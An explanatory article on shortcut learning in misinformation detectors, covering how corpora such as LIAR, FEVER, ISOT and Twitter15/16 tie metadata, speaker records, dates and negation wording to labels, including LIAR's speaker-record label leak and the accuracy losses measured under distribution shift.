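# Shortcut learning in misinformation detectors: metadata, numerical claims and emotional wording as stand-ins for falsity

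## What a misinformation detector learns, and what a shortcut is

A misinformation detector is a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. It takes a text, such as a news article, a social media post or a sentence from a speech, and labels it as misinformation or not. The main reason to build one is volume. False posts can reach enormous audiences before a human fact-checker publishes a correction, as the survey *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) points out.

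Many detectors learn from texts already labelled true or false. A training procedure adjusts the program until its output matches the labels. The procedure has no access to veracity, meaning whether a claim is true as opposed to how it is written or who made it. It has only the labels, so it favours any feature that separates the two groups. If the false texts in the collection tend to come from certain speakers, contain more figures or sound angrier, the detector can use those features to score well without getting any better at telling truth from falsehood. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

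### From labelled texts to a verdict

*Detecting Opinion Spam and Fake News Using N-gram Analysis and Semantic Similarity* (Ahmed, 2017), a master's thesis at the University of Victoria, describes a detector of the simplest kind, built in typical steps. It starts with a labelled collection of texts, called the corpus. The program lowercases each text and removes punctuation and very common words such as "the". It then turns the text into a list of numbers called features, one for each word or short phrase in the vocabulary. A popular way to calculate them is TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's share of the text by a factor that shrinks as the word appears in more of the corpus's documents. In Ahmed's example, "people" makes up 5 of a document's 200 words and occurs in 100 of 500 documents, so its value is (5/200) × (1 + log 5), or about 0.04.

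A classifier then combines the features into a score. In logistic regression, one of the standard choices, the score for a text with features $x$ is

$$P(\text{false}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight per feature and $b$ is a constant. Training means choosing the weights that make the scores fit the labels as closely as possible, averaged over all the training texts. Last comes a threshold, often 0.5: the detector flags anything that scores above it. Developers usually hold back part of the corpus. They use one portion (the validation set) to choose between models and another (the test set) to measure the winner.

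Newer detectors replace the word counts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from the whole text. For instance, in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) used a small language model, DistilBERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a single layer of weights on top. Training still fits the weights to labeled texts, and the detector still compares each text's score with a threshold.

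Six measures of success recur, all with misinformation as the "positive" class. A true positive (TP) is misinformation that the detector flagged, a false positive (FP) is a true or legitimate text that it flagged, and a false negative (FN) is misinformation that it missed.

- Accuracy is the share of all texts that get the right label.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are misinformation, TP/(TP+FP).
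- Recall is the share of the misinformation that the detector flags, TP/(TP+FN).
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P+R).
- ROC-AUC is the probability that a random piece of misinformation scores higher than a random legitimate text; guessing gives 0.5.
- Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold drops; random scores give roughly the base rate, the share of all texts that are misinformation.

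The first four depend on the threshold, while the last two depend only on how the scores rank the texts. Some papers report macro-F1, the average of each label's F1 score, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

### Two corpora and four kinds of detector

Two datasets are used very often in this research. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced LIAR, a set of 12,836 short statements that editors at the fact-checking website PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Each statement comes with metadata, information attached to a text but not part of it, such as the speaker, their party and the occasion. ISOT, named after the ISOT research lab at the University of Victoria, contains 21,417 full articles from the news agency Reuters, labelled real, and 23,481 from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged, labelled fake. An article's label depends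 on its publisher, whether or not the article itself is accurate.

Detectors differ mainly in their input. Some get only text. The best version of Ahmed's text-only detector reached 92% accuracy on 2,000 political articles, half of them fake.

A second kind of detector also uses metadata. Wang trained one neural network on LIAR's statements alone and another on the statements plus all the metadata. The first chose the correct label out of six 27.0% of the time and the second 27.4%, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common label. On a test set of 1,283 statements, the metadata added about five correct answers.

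The third kind takes a claim together with passages of evidence that a person or search system has retrieved. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave language models 300 real claims, each with a packet of passages, and asked for one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. The best single model was right on 186. The team then removed the relevant passages, leaving only ones written for other claims, and the systems still issued a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may rest on facts the models remembered from training, so they aren't necessarily all errors, but they show that putting evidence in the input doesn't guarantee that the verdict comes from it.

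The fourth kind is a general-purpose language model, not trained for the task, that a user asks whether a claim is true. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such models on claims drawn from Community Notes, the crowdsourced corrections on the social network X. Grok-4.3 scored a macro-F1 of 53.85 out of 100 from the claim and its date alone, and 83.8 with web search, which also makes it a detector of the third kind. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap with models from 2024 and early 2025. On thousands of PolitiFact claims, standard models scored a macro-F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3 unaided, and up to 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so much of that gain comes from looking up the answer.

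The difference in inputs matters for shortcuts because many claims can't be judged from their wording. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, had eight experts and one AI system assess claims from 29 corpora, and all nine found that at least half were impossible to check without a web search. A text-only detector that does well on such claims is probably relying on cues that don't establish whether they are true.

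### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition. It sorts the decision rules a model might learn by how widely they succeed. Many rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts succeed on new examples from the same source but fail when the data changes in a systematic way. The intended rule succeeds in all these cases.

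"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the toy example of a network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but guessed at random when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. The paper also describes a real system that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

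The standard check, a held-out test set, exposes overfitting but not shortcuts, because it comes from the same corpus as the training set and contains the same accidental patterns. The failure appears only under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

A feature that a model uses in place of the thing it should be measuring is a proxy. Star position is a proxy for shape, and for a misinformation detector the proxies of interest are surface features that stand in for veracity. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of the ISOT corpus, puts this formally. Write a document as a pair $(s, c)$, where $c$ is the content that bears on whether it is true and $s$ is its surface signature. Let $y$ be the label. Then the corpus invites a shortcut when

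$$I(s;y)\big|_{\text{corpus}} \gg I(s;y)\big|_{\text{use}}$$

$I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing $s$ reduces uncertainty about $y$, and it is zero when the two are unrelated. The formula means that the label depends far more on $s$ in the corpus than it does where the detector will be used. For Verma, $s$ is a publisher's house style, but it could also be a speaker's name, the presence of a statistic or an angry tone.

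Training minimises error on the corpus, which does not favour $c$ over $s$ and usually favours $s$, because spotting a style is easier than checking a claim. Geirhos and colleagues note that a network trained with the most common objective tends to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and that more data of the same sort rarely removes the opportunity for shortcuts.

The split into $s$ and $c$ is harder to make in real sentences than in theory. *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications* (2021) divides texts in a similar way and treats the task-specific part as unmeasurable. One of the LIAR statements is Donald Trump's remark that US gross domestic product is "never below zero". PolitiFact rated it "pants on fire" because growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years. Another is Nancy Pelosi's claim that under the health care law "everybody" would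 have lower rates, which PolitiFact rated false because some people would pay more. A detector could count the words "never" and "everybody", so they are part of the surface, but they are also what made the two statements false. A detector that learned to flag such words would be right about both statements, but it would also flag true statements containing "never".

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 claims, half of them false. The 400 claims with emotive wording are false more often than the 600 neutral ones. A very simple detector flags every emotive claim and passes every neutral one. Suppose it is then applied to another 1,000 claims, where the neutral ones are false more often.

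| | Corpus: false | Corpus: true | In use: false | In use: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotive (flagged) | 300 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Neutral (passed) | 200 | 400 | 400 | 200 |

In the corpus, the rule classifies 300 false claims and 400 true ones correctly, which gives 70% accuracy, 75% precision and 60% recall. A test set drawn at random from the same corpus would give about the same figures. In use, the rule classifies only 100 false claims and 200 true ones correctly, so its accuracy is 30%, worse than a coin toss. Precision falls to 25% and recall to 20%.

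Little else has changed. Half the claims are still false, so a different base rate can't explain the change. The detector still flags 400 claims in every 1,000, so someone watching only its output wouldn't notice a difference.

The example also shows that the inequality above covers a cue that fades but does not cover one that reverses, which does more damage. The mutual information between wording and label is about 0.12 bits in both halves of the table, because mutual information measures how strongly two things are related and ignores the direction. If the cue had faded completely, so that emotive and neutral claims were equally likely to be false, the mutual information would be zero and the rule would be right half the time. In both cases, the probability of falsity given the cue differs between the corpus and where the detector is used.

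### Correlated, but not evidence

In that corpus, emotive wording is in one sense evidence that a claim is false. A claim picked at random is false with probability 0.5, and an emotive claim with probability 0.75. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a spurious correlation by this kind of gap between two probabilities. A fact-checking desk with more claims than it can check could still sensibly start with the emotive ones, as long as the pattern held.

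But rewriting one of the 300 false emotive claims in a flat tone leaves it just as false, and the detector no longer flags it. If one of the 400 true neutral claims is rewritten in angry language, the detector flags it, though no fact has changed. Tone indicates which group a claim came from and how often that group's claims have been false, but it gives no information about the facts that make a particular claim true or false. The 42 episodes of negative growth, by contrast, are evidence against "never below zero" in any corpus, whatever the tone and whoever says it.

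Papers disagree about when a correlation counts as spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) discusses a strict proposal under which a single feature is spuriously correlated with the label whenever it changes the label's probabilities at all. That would make "never" spurious in every corpus where it predicts anything, even if it predicts falsity because people overclaim. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines spuriousness by whether the feature is relevant to the task, which fits "never" better but requires someone to decide what is relevant. It also reserves the word "shortcut" for cases where a model relies on the correlation. That restriction matters because a corpus may contain dozens of spurious correlations and, as *UNMASK* allows, a detector may use only some of them.

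How long a correlation lasts depends on where it came from. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three origins, each easy to imagine in misinformation data. The label may generate the feature, as when people who invent stories add outrage to make them spread. A common cause may produce both, as when a partisan outlet has a shrill house style and also checks its facts badly. Or the selection of examples may create the correlation, as when fact-checkers choose emotive claims mainly when they already suspect them, but choose neutral claims for many reasons. In this last case, the correlation may not exist outside the corpus.

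## How fake-news corpora tie surface features to labels

Checking claims by hand is slow, so people who build corpora look for ways to do less of it. They apply one verdict to many posts, reuse verdicts published by fact-checking websites, or pay workers to write false claims. Some label whole publishers instead of individual texts, as in ISOT. Each method leaves patterns in the corpus that have little to do with whether a claim is true.

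### One verdict for many posts

The clearest measurements come from rumour detection, which classifies social media posts, often together with their replies and reposts. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) examines three widely used collections of tweets: Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. Such a corpus usually starts with a newsworthy event, often one that a fact-checking site has already ruled on. A script takes keywords from the claim, searches the platform for them and keeps the influential posts. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, every post is then labelled with the verdict on its event, so the 1,490 posts in Twitter15 share only 298 verdicts.

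The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. All 80 posts about it are labelled "true", and 78 contain the words "paul walker". If researchers split the corpus at random, some of these posts land in the training set and others in the test set, so a detector can classify the test posts correctly by learning to predict "true" whenever the name appears. Some test posts are word-for-word copies of training posts. Events with more than five posts that share a label make up over 70% of both Twitter corpora, and in PHEME five events make up 96%.

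Wu and Hooi tested eight existing models on the usual random splits and on splits in which no event appeared in both training and test data. The four labels (true, false, unverified and non-rumour) are roughly equal in size, so random guessing gets about 25% accuracy.

| Corpus | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, events kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
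| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

Any detector would suffer some of that loss, because new events bring new vocabulary. But detectors are meant to handle unfamiliar rumours, and the best of the eight was right on less than half of them. The smaller drop on PHEME, where annotators labelled each post separately, fits the explanation. This is weak support, though, because PHEME has only nine events and differs from the other two corpora in other ways.

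Event-level verdicts also produce wrong labels. The fact-checking site Snopes rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because someone had fabricated the image. The keyword search then collected a tweet linking to an authentic Reuters photograph of the subject, and Twitter15 labels that tweet false too.

Merging sources creates a separate shortcut. To balance their labels, the Twitter corpora combine several earlier collections and add tweets from verified news accounts. Every tweet that Twitter16 took from one earlier study is labelled "true", and those tweets spread faster and drew fewer interactions than most of the others. Wu and Hooi trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, using only the number of interactions each post had and how long they went on. Keeping events apart, which removes another shortcut, did not remove this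 one. The forest still reached 44.2% on Twitter15 and 55.6% on Twitter16, beating all eight models without using any text. On PHEME, which has a single source, it got 26.9%, about the same as guessing.

Thibault and colleagues found that the leading digits of a tweet's ID number, which indicate roughly when it was posted, are an even cruder cue in the same corpora. A random forest given only the first three digits separated true from false tweets with a macro-F1 of 85.6 out of 100 on Twitter15 and 95.9 on Twitter16, compared with about 50 for random guessing. This worked because the collectors had gathered true and false posts from different periods.

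Wu and Hooi tried to remedy this by giving the model the other posts by the same publisher. When training and test events were kept separate, its accuracy was higher than the best earlier model's by 19.0 points on Twitter15 and 20.6 on Twitter16, but only by 2.9 on PHEME. It's debatable whether this solves the problem, because the method relies on most publishers in these corpora having posts under only one label, and that depends partly on which of their posts the collectors picked up.

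### What fact-checkers choose to check

LIAR and many other corpora take both claims and verdicts from fact-checking sites. Even if the verdicts are careful, the claims are not a random sample. In *Principles of PolitiFact*, the site's founding editor, Adair (2013), wrote that before choosing a statement, staff ask whether it can be verified, may mislead, matters, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder if it was true. He said more bluntly on television in 2009, as quoted by Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota site, that if the staff think an official or talk show host is wrong, they check the statement.

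The speaker also affects which statements get checked. Holan (2018), a later editor of PolitiFact, wrote in *PolitiFact is not biased* that the site tends to check more statements from a person or party with a series of inaccurate ones. A later version of PolitiFact's guidelines, *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, adds that the site checks the party in power more often, and that Facebook and TikTok send it posts they suspect.

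These rules make sense for a newsroom with limited staff, but they leave a corpus short of ordinary true statements that nobody doubted. Decisions about what to publish remove more of them. *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020), a review of datasets for picking out claims worth checking, notes that FactCheck.org doesn't list the claims for which its staff found enough evidence early on. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) reports that British fact-checkers don't publish every investigation either, which tilts the public record towards false claims and clear-cut cases.

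Editors' choice of which statements to check can turn a speaker's name into a cue for falsity. In an invented example, two politicians each make 1,000 checkable statements, 200 of them false. Politician A has a reputation for inventing things, so the editors look for statements that sound dubious and check 60% of A's false statements and 5% of the true ones. Politician B holds high office, so they look for newsworthy statements and check 20% of B's false statements and 10% of the true ones.

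| | False, checked | True, checked | Share false in the corpus | Real share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 120 | 40 | 75% | 20% |
| Politician B | 40 | 80 | 33% | 20% |

Although every verdict in the example is correct and the two politicians are equally reliable, a detector trained on these 280 statements would learn to associate A's name with the label "false".

Fact-checking sites differ in which claims they select. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 10,710 PolitiFact articles with 11,639 from Snopes, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. PolitiFact rated 10.95% of its claims true or mostly true, and Snopes 28.65%. This gap probably comes from what each site picks, because PolitiFact had also checked 749 of the Snopes claims (about 6%), and only one of those had a contradictory verdict after adjusting for differences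 in rating scales, wording and timing. A detector trained on one site and moved to the other would therefore meet a different proportion of true claims, even though the sites rarely disagree about the same claim. The overlap between sites can be much larger. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Washington Post had also checked 77.4% of the Donald Trump statements that PolitiFact checked.

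Politicians' names are correlated with fact-checkers' verdicts, so a detector can learn them as cues for falsity. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) searched 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked between 2008 and 2023 for the names of 3,703 American politicians. After adjusting for statement length, year, closeness to an election and the individual fact-checker, they found that the odds of mentioning a Democrat were 88.1% higher in false statements than in true ones, while the odds of mentioning a Republican were 26.5% lower. If 10% of true statements named a Democrat, an 88.1% increase in the odds would mean that about 17% of false ones did. The Republican association was stronger during Trump's first term than under Barack Obama, so a detector that learned it in one period may be less accurate in another.

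The study can't show how much of this comes from editors' choices. False statements attacking Democrats may have been more common to begin with, and the team found that the false statements leaned pro-Republican overall. Either way, a detector can use the name to predict the label in this corpus.

### Claims written to order

The false statements in FEVER, a corpus of 185,445 claims, come from workers who wrote claims based on Wikipedia and altered many of them. The task is to decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to judge it.

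Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained models on FEVER claims without the evidence. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3%, since the three labels are equally common. InferSent, a sentence classifier, scored 57.3%, and BERT, a stronger language model, scored 61.7%, 8 points behind the leading system that read the evidence.

Part of that accuracy could come from knowledge rather than a shortcut, since a model that has learned facts about the world might recognise a false claim. BERT had trained on Wikipedia, so the team used InferSent to check. They replaced its pretrained word representations, which carry some world knowledge, with random ones. Accuracy dropped only from 57.3% to 54.1%, so most of the advantage over guessing came from patterns within FEVER.

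To find the patterns, the team scored every word pair $w$ against every label $l$ by local mutual information:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The first factor is higher for phrases that are common with that label, and the second is higher for phrases that make the label more likely than usual. Without the first factor, the list would fill up with rare phrases that happened to occur once or twice under one label. For "refuted", the top word pair was "did not". In the training data, 83% of the claims containing it were refuted, although refuted claims are only about a fifth of FEVER. The figures were 90% for "yet to", 87% for "refused to" and 88% for "failed to". These phrases are common in refuted claims because people told to make a true sentence false often just negate it.

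To find out whether systems that read the evidence also rely on such phrases, Schuster and colleagues built test pairs in which no phrase in the claim predicted the label. The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7% on a two-way choice. (Reweighting the training examples helped other models a little.)

*Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes AmbiFC under an earlier name. Instead of using invented claims, its builders had workers turn yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine into statements, keeping as many of the original words as possible. "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild." Workers did not have to make up false claims, so they had less opportunity to introduce habitual negations.

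A claim-only BERT did only slightly better on AmbiFC than the baseline of always choosing the most common label. It scored 71.7% against 68.6% with supported and refuted labels, and 62.2% against 60.5% with a neutral label added. These gains covered 10% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score with two labels and 4% with three, compared with 43% on FEVER.

That contrast is real, but it makes AmbiFC look somewhat better than it is. Its labels belong to a claim paired with one section of a Wikipedia article, with between five and six sections per claim. For 15% of claims, one section supports the claim and another refutes it. For example, a drinking age of 18 is right for the United Kingdom and wrong for the United States. A model that never sees the section can't score close to 100% on such data, however many cues the claims contain. Some cues also remained after the rewriting.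 Phrases such as "has never" were still strongly associated with one label, although they and similar phrases account for less than 2% of the corpus.

Corpora of real claims can also tie surface features to labels. Thorne and colleagues point to MultiFC, a collection of claims from fact-checking websites, where models given only the claim could outperform models that were also given evidence.

### A keyword test for many corpora

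Studies like these examine one or a few corpora by hand. Thibault and colleagues wanted a check that anyone could run on any corpus. They removed stop-words (very common words such as "the" and "not"), kept the 40 most frequent remaining words, and trained a random forest to predict true or false from those words alone. A corpus failed if the forest did much better than random guessing, which scores a macro-F1 of about 50. Six of the 26 claim corpora they scored failed, as did six of the eight corpora of longer texts.

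| Corpus | Length of texts | Macro-F1 from 40 words | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFND | Claims | 82.2 | Experts |
| MM-COVID | Claims | 77.1 | Experts |
| TruthSeeker2023 | Claims | 66.8 | Crowd workers |
| Twitter16 | Claims | 66.4 | Experts |
| Twitter15 | Claims | 62.2 | Experts |
| CoAID | Claims | 60.9 | Publisher if true, experts if false |
| ISOT | Paragraphs | 91.8 | Publisher |
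| BanFakeNews | Paragraphs | 91.8 | Crowd workers |
| TI-CNN | Paragraphs | 89.1 | Publisher |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | Paragraphs | 72.2 | Publisher |
| Celebrity | Paragraphs | 64.0 | Publisher |
| CT-FAN | Paragraphs | 62.2 | Publisher |

Five of the six paragraph corpora that failed take their labels from the publisher. The two that passed relied on crowd workers instead, who labelled the articles in FA-KES and wrote the fake ones in FakeNewsAMT.

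Some single words almost determine the label. In TruthSeeker2023, all 2,584 tweets containing "Harris" are labelled false, as are 10,620 of the 10,664 containing "Biden", while 63% of those containing "Trump" are labelled true. In IFND, a corpus of Indian news, 99.8% of the 9,384 claims containing the word "fact" are labelled false. This is probably because the false items include the words "fact check" from the sites that debunked them, which would reveal the label.

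Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. FEVER passed with a score of 41.3, despite the telltale phrases Schuster and colleagues found there. The test looks at single words and removes stop-words, including "not", so "did not" is lost before the text reaches the forest. Rarer phrases such as "refused to" are unlikely to make the top 40.

A second reason is how macro-F1 is calculated. Excluding the undecided claims, 70.4% of FEVER's claims are true. A classifier that labels every claim true earns an F1 of 82.6 on the true claims and 0 on the false ones, which averages to 41.3, exactly the forest's score. The forest therefore probably labeled every claim true. In an unbalanced corpus, a word can raise the chance that a claim is false from 30% to 45% and the forest will still predict "true", so the cue doesn't affect the score. A detector that outputs probabilities, or uses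 a lower threshold for calling a claim false, could still use the cue.

The test also doesn't cover anything outside the words, such as the speaker or the date. The claim corpus Rumors passed with 45.6, but a random forest given only the date of each item scored 74.2. Thibault and colleagues could run the date test on only 19 of their 45 corpora, because the others contained neither dates nor tweet IDs.

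## Metadata: who spoke, their record, and how much is attached

Metadata other than dates can also predict a text's label. A detector can use the contents of a metadata field, such as the speaker's name or party. It can use the speaker record, a count of the verdicts fact-checkers have given the same person, called credit history in LIAR. It can also use metadata density, which is how much metadata comes with a text regardless of what it says, such as the number of fields the collectors filled in or the number of links, hashtags and mentions in a post. There is plenty of evidence that the speaker record raises detectors' scores, a fair amount of evidence about names, and very little about density.

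### Names and parties

On LIAR, single metadata fields were of little use. Wang added one field at a time to a network that labelled 27.0% of the test statements correctly from their text. Every version did worse, from 23.5% with the statement's subject to 25.8% with the speaker's job title. Adding the speaker's name lowered test accuracy to 24.8%, although it raised validation accuracy from 26.0% to 27.7%. The validation and test sets have only about 1,280 statements each, so some of these differences are probably chance, but nothing here suggests that a name or a party helped much.

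The network may have had too few examples of each speaker. *A Decision-Based Heterogenous Graph Attention Network for Multi-Class Fake News Detection* (2025) counts 3,318 speakers in LIAR, an average of fewer than four statements each.

News items mention the same people, companies and places over and over, so a detector has more chance to memorise how often each name goes with a false story. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, found strong patterns of this kind in posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, but the patterns did not last. These are six of the ten names they list, starting with the largest change:

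| Name | Fake posts, 2010–2017 | Fake posts, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Lionel Messi | 0% of 8 | 89% of 95 |
| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 | 67% of 144 |
| Nanjing | 69% of 158 | 8% of 51 |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 | 27% of 59 |
| Beijing | 51% of 543 | 32% of 197 |
| Apple | 62% of 66 | 74% of 86 |

Some of the early figures rest on very few posts, such as the eight about Messi, and the figure for Apple hardly changed. But Nanjing appears in 158 of the earlier posts. A detector that learned from those posts to treat the name as a sign of falsity would have been wrong about nearly all the 2018 posts it flagged for that reason. This is the same reversal as in the worked example of emotive claims, but in real data.

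Zhu and colleagues tried to stop detectors from learning these associations. They trained an ordinary detector, which reads the whole post, together with a second model that gets only the names in it. During training, the prediction combined the two models' scores:

$$\hat{y}=\sigma\big(0.8\,r_P+0.2\,r_E\big)$$

Here $r_P$ is the detector's score, $r_E$ is the score of the name-only model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The name-only model already accounts for whatever the names predict, so learning those patterns reduces the detector's training loss less. After training, the team discarded the name-only model and used $\sigma(r_P)$.

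They tested the method on five detectors, training on items from before 2018 and testing on items from 2018. Macro-F1 rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop, an English-language corpus. On ten months of data from a working detection system in 2021, with 774 fake items among nearly 32,000, macro-F1 improved by 0.6% to 2.6% relative to the original detectors. The team then put the best version into service.

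These gains are modest given how large the problem looks in the table. The detectors may not have depended much on names, or the method may remove only part of the dependence, and the experiment doesn't show which. The whole gain also can't be attributed to the name-only model, because the team randomly deleted or masked words and names during training as well.

A detector can also classify articles fairly accurately from names alone. Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, reduced each article in the news corpus ReCOVery to its named entities (mostly people, places and organisations), about 9% of the text. A language model trained on those lists reached 86.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for the full articles and about 65% for calling every article true. The author field alone gave 77.0%. Neither input contains the claims an article makes, so the model could not have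 been checking them.

### The leak in LIAR's speaker record

A speaker record replaces a name with five numbers, so a detector can use it even for someone who never appeared in the training data. Wang gives the record of Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential candidate, as {19, 32, 34, 58, 33}. These are the numbers of his statements rated "pants on fire", "false", "barely true", "half true" and "mostly true", and the record leaves out those rated "true".

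The counts include the verdict on the statement the detector is supposed to classify. Wang points this out and tells users to subtract the current label before running prediction experiments. The table shows why, using Romney and three invented speakers, with the counts in the same order as above.

| Speaker | Verdict on this statement | Record in LIAR | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, checked once | False | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
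| B, checked once | True | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| C, checked three times | False | 0, 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |
| Mitt Romney | False | 19, 32, 34, 58, 33 | 19, 31, 34, 58, 33 |

Speaker A's record reveals the label, and so does speaker B's. LIAR has no column for "true", but speaker B's five zeros can only mean "true", because any other verdict would have added a 1 to one of the columns. Speaker C's record rules out three of the six labels. Romney's reveals almost nothing, since removing one verdict only changes his share of "false" ratings from 18.2% to 17.7%.

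The leak is therefore worst for speakers PolitiFact rarely checked. LIAR must contain many of them, because it averages under four statements per speaker and a few politicians account for many each.

*Speaker2Credit* (Kirilin and Strube, 2018) includes the missing column in a table of speakers' records with all six counts, but anyone who uses the table still has to remove the current verdict from the counts.

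Subtraction may also leave a fainter trace of the label. After subtraction, Romney's "false" statements have a 31 in the second position, his "half true" statements have a 57 in the fourth, and his "true" statements have unreduced counts. A flexible enough model could learn his usual counts and detect which one is lower. It is unclear whether any detector trained on LIAR does this. A cleaner method would count only the verdicts PolitiFact had published before the statement, which are also the only ones a detector in use would have. But the list of LIAR's columns in *Sentimental LIAR* (2020) includes no date, so a researcher would have to find the dates elsewhere.

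### How much the record adds

Long, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection Through Multi-Perspective Speaker Profiles*, reported the first big gain, with accuracy on the six labels 14.5 points above the previous best. They gave a neural network each speaker's party, job title, location and record, both as extra input and to help it decide which words in the statement to weight most. Because they added the whole profile at once, the gain can't be traced to any one part of it.

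Later experiments suggest that much of the useful metadata is in the speaker's record. In *To trust a LIAR*, Mifsud, Layfield and colleagues (2021) left out names, jobs and parties, and trained a small neural network on the record alone. It chose the correct label from six options 44.6% of the time. BERT, trained on the statements alone, was correct 27.7% of the time, and the two together reached 48.2%.

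They then shuffled the statements in the training set, so that each record and label came with somebody else's words. BERT alone dropped to 20.7%, about what one gets by always guessing the most common label. BERT with the record still scored 45.4%, about three points less than with the right words.

*Explainable Stacked Ensemble Learning for Fake News Detection using Text and Metadata* (Parves and Shill, September 2026) found the same imbalance with only two labels. Parves and Shill merged "pants on fire", "false" and "barely true" into "fake" and the rest into "real". They trained BERT on the statements and XGBoost, a classifier that adds up many small decision trees, on the metadata. They then combined the two outputs with a logistic regression.

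| | Labels | Most common label | Text only | Metadata only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mifsud and colleagues (record only) | 6 | 20.8% | 27.7% | 44.6% | 48.2% |
| Parves and Shill (record and other fields) | 2 | 56.4% | 63.1% | 72.8% | 75.1% |

In the paper's breakdown, metadata accounted for 73.8% of the combined model's decisions and text for 26.2%. The 2.4-point gain from adding text to metadata narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0503).

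Parves and Shill also measured how much each metadata feature affected the predictions. The most influential was a "credibility score" they derived from the speaker's record, followed by the "barely true" count and a "false rate". Party, state and job title were not among their top eight features.

Neither study mentions subtracting the current verdict. Parves and Shill describe how they prepared the metadata, even explaining how they grouped rare job titles, but say only that they used the five counts and several figures calculated from them. If they left the verdict in, those calculations would make the leak easier to exploit. Assuming "false rate" means the share of a speaker's verdicts that were false, a speaker checked once would have a rate of 0 or 1, which would reveal whether the current claim was rated false.

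So their 72.8% and the 44.6% of Mifsud and colleagues may be too high, by an unknown amount. The leak can't explain all of the accuracy, since a frequently checked politician's record would still predict something after the current verdict was subtracted. An easy test would be to report accuracy separately for speakers with a single verdict, which should be close to 100% if the counts still include the current verdict.

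When Wang added the record to the text, test accuracy fell from 27.0% to 24.1%, whereas Mifsud and colleagues got far higher accuracy from the record alone. Wang's network may have handled the numbers poorly, or Wang may have followed the instruction to subtract when the later teams did not. The published results don't show which explanation matters more.

### Is a track record fair evidence?

Once the leak is removed, the usual defence of using a speaker's record is that it is a reasonable prior, meaning a starting estimate that one revises as evidence comes in. People often judge each other this way. *A Survey of Fake News* (2018) goes further and discusses treating every article from an unreliable outlet as fake, which it says "might seem arbitrary" but is efficient. It acknowledges that such outlets can also publish true stories.

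There is also some evidence that writers are consistent in publishing either true or fake articles. Sitaula, Mohan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility-based Fake News Detection*, studied 406 articles from collections based on PolitiFact and BuzzFeed. Of the 69 authors with at least two dated articles, 58 had written only true ones or only fake ones.

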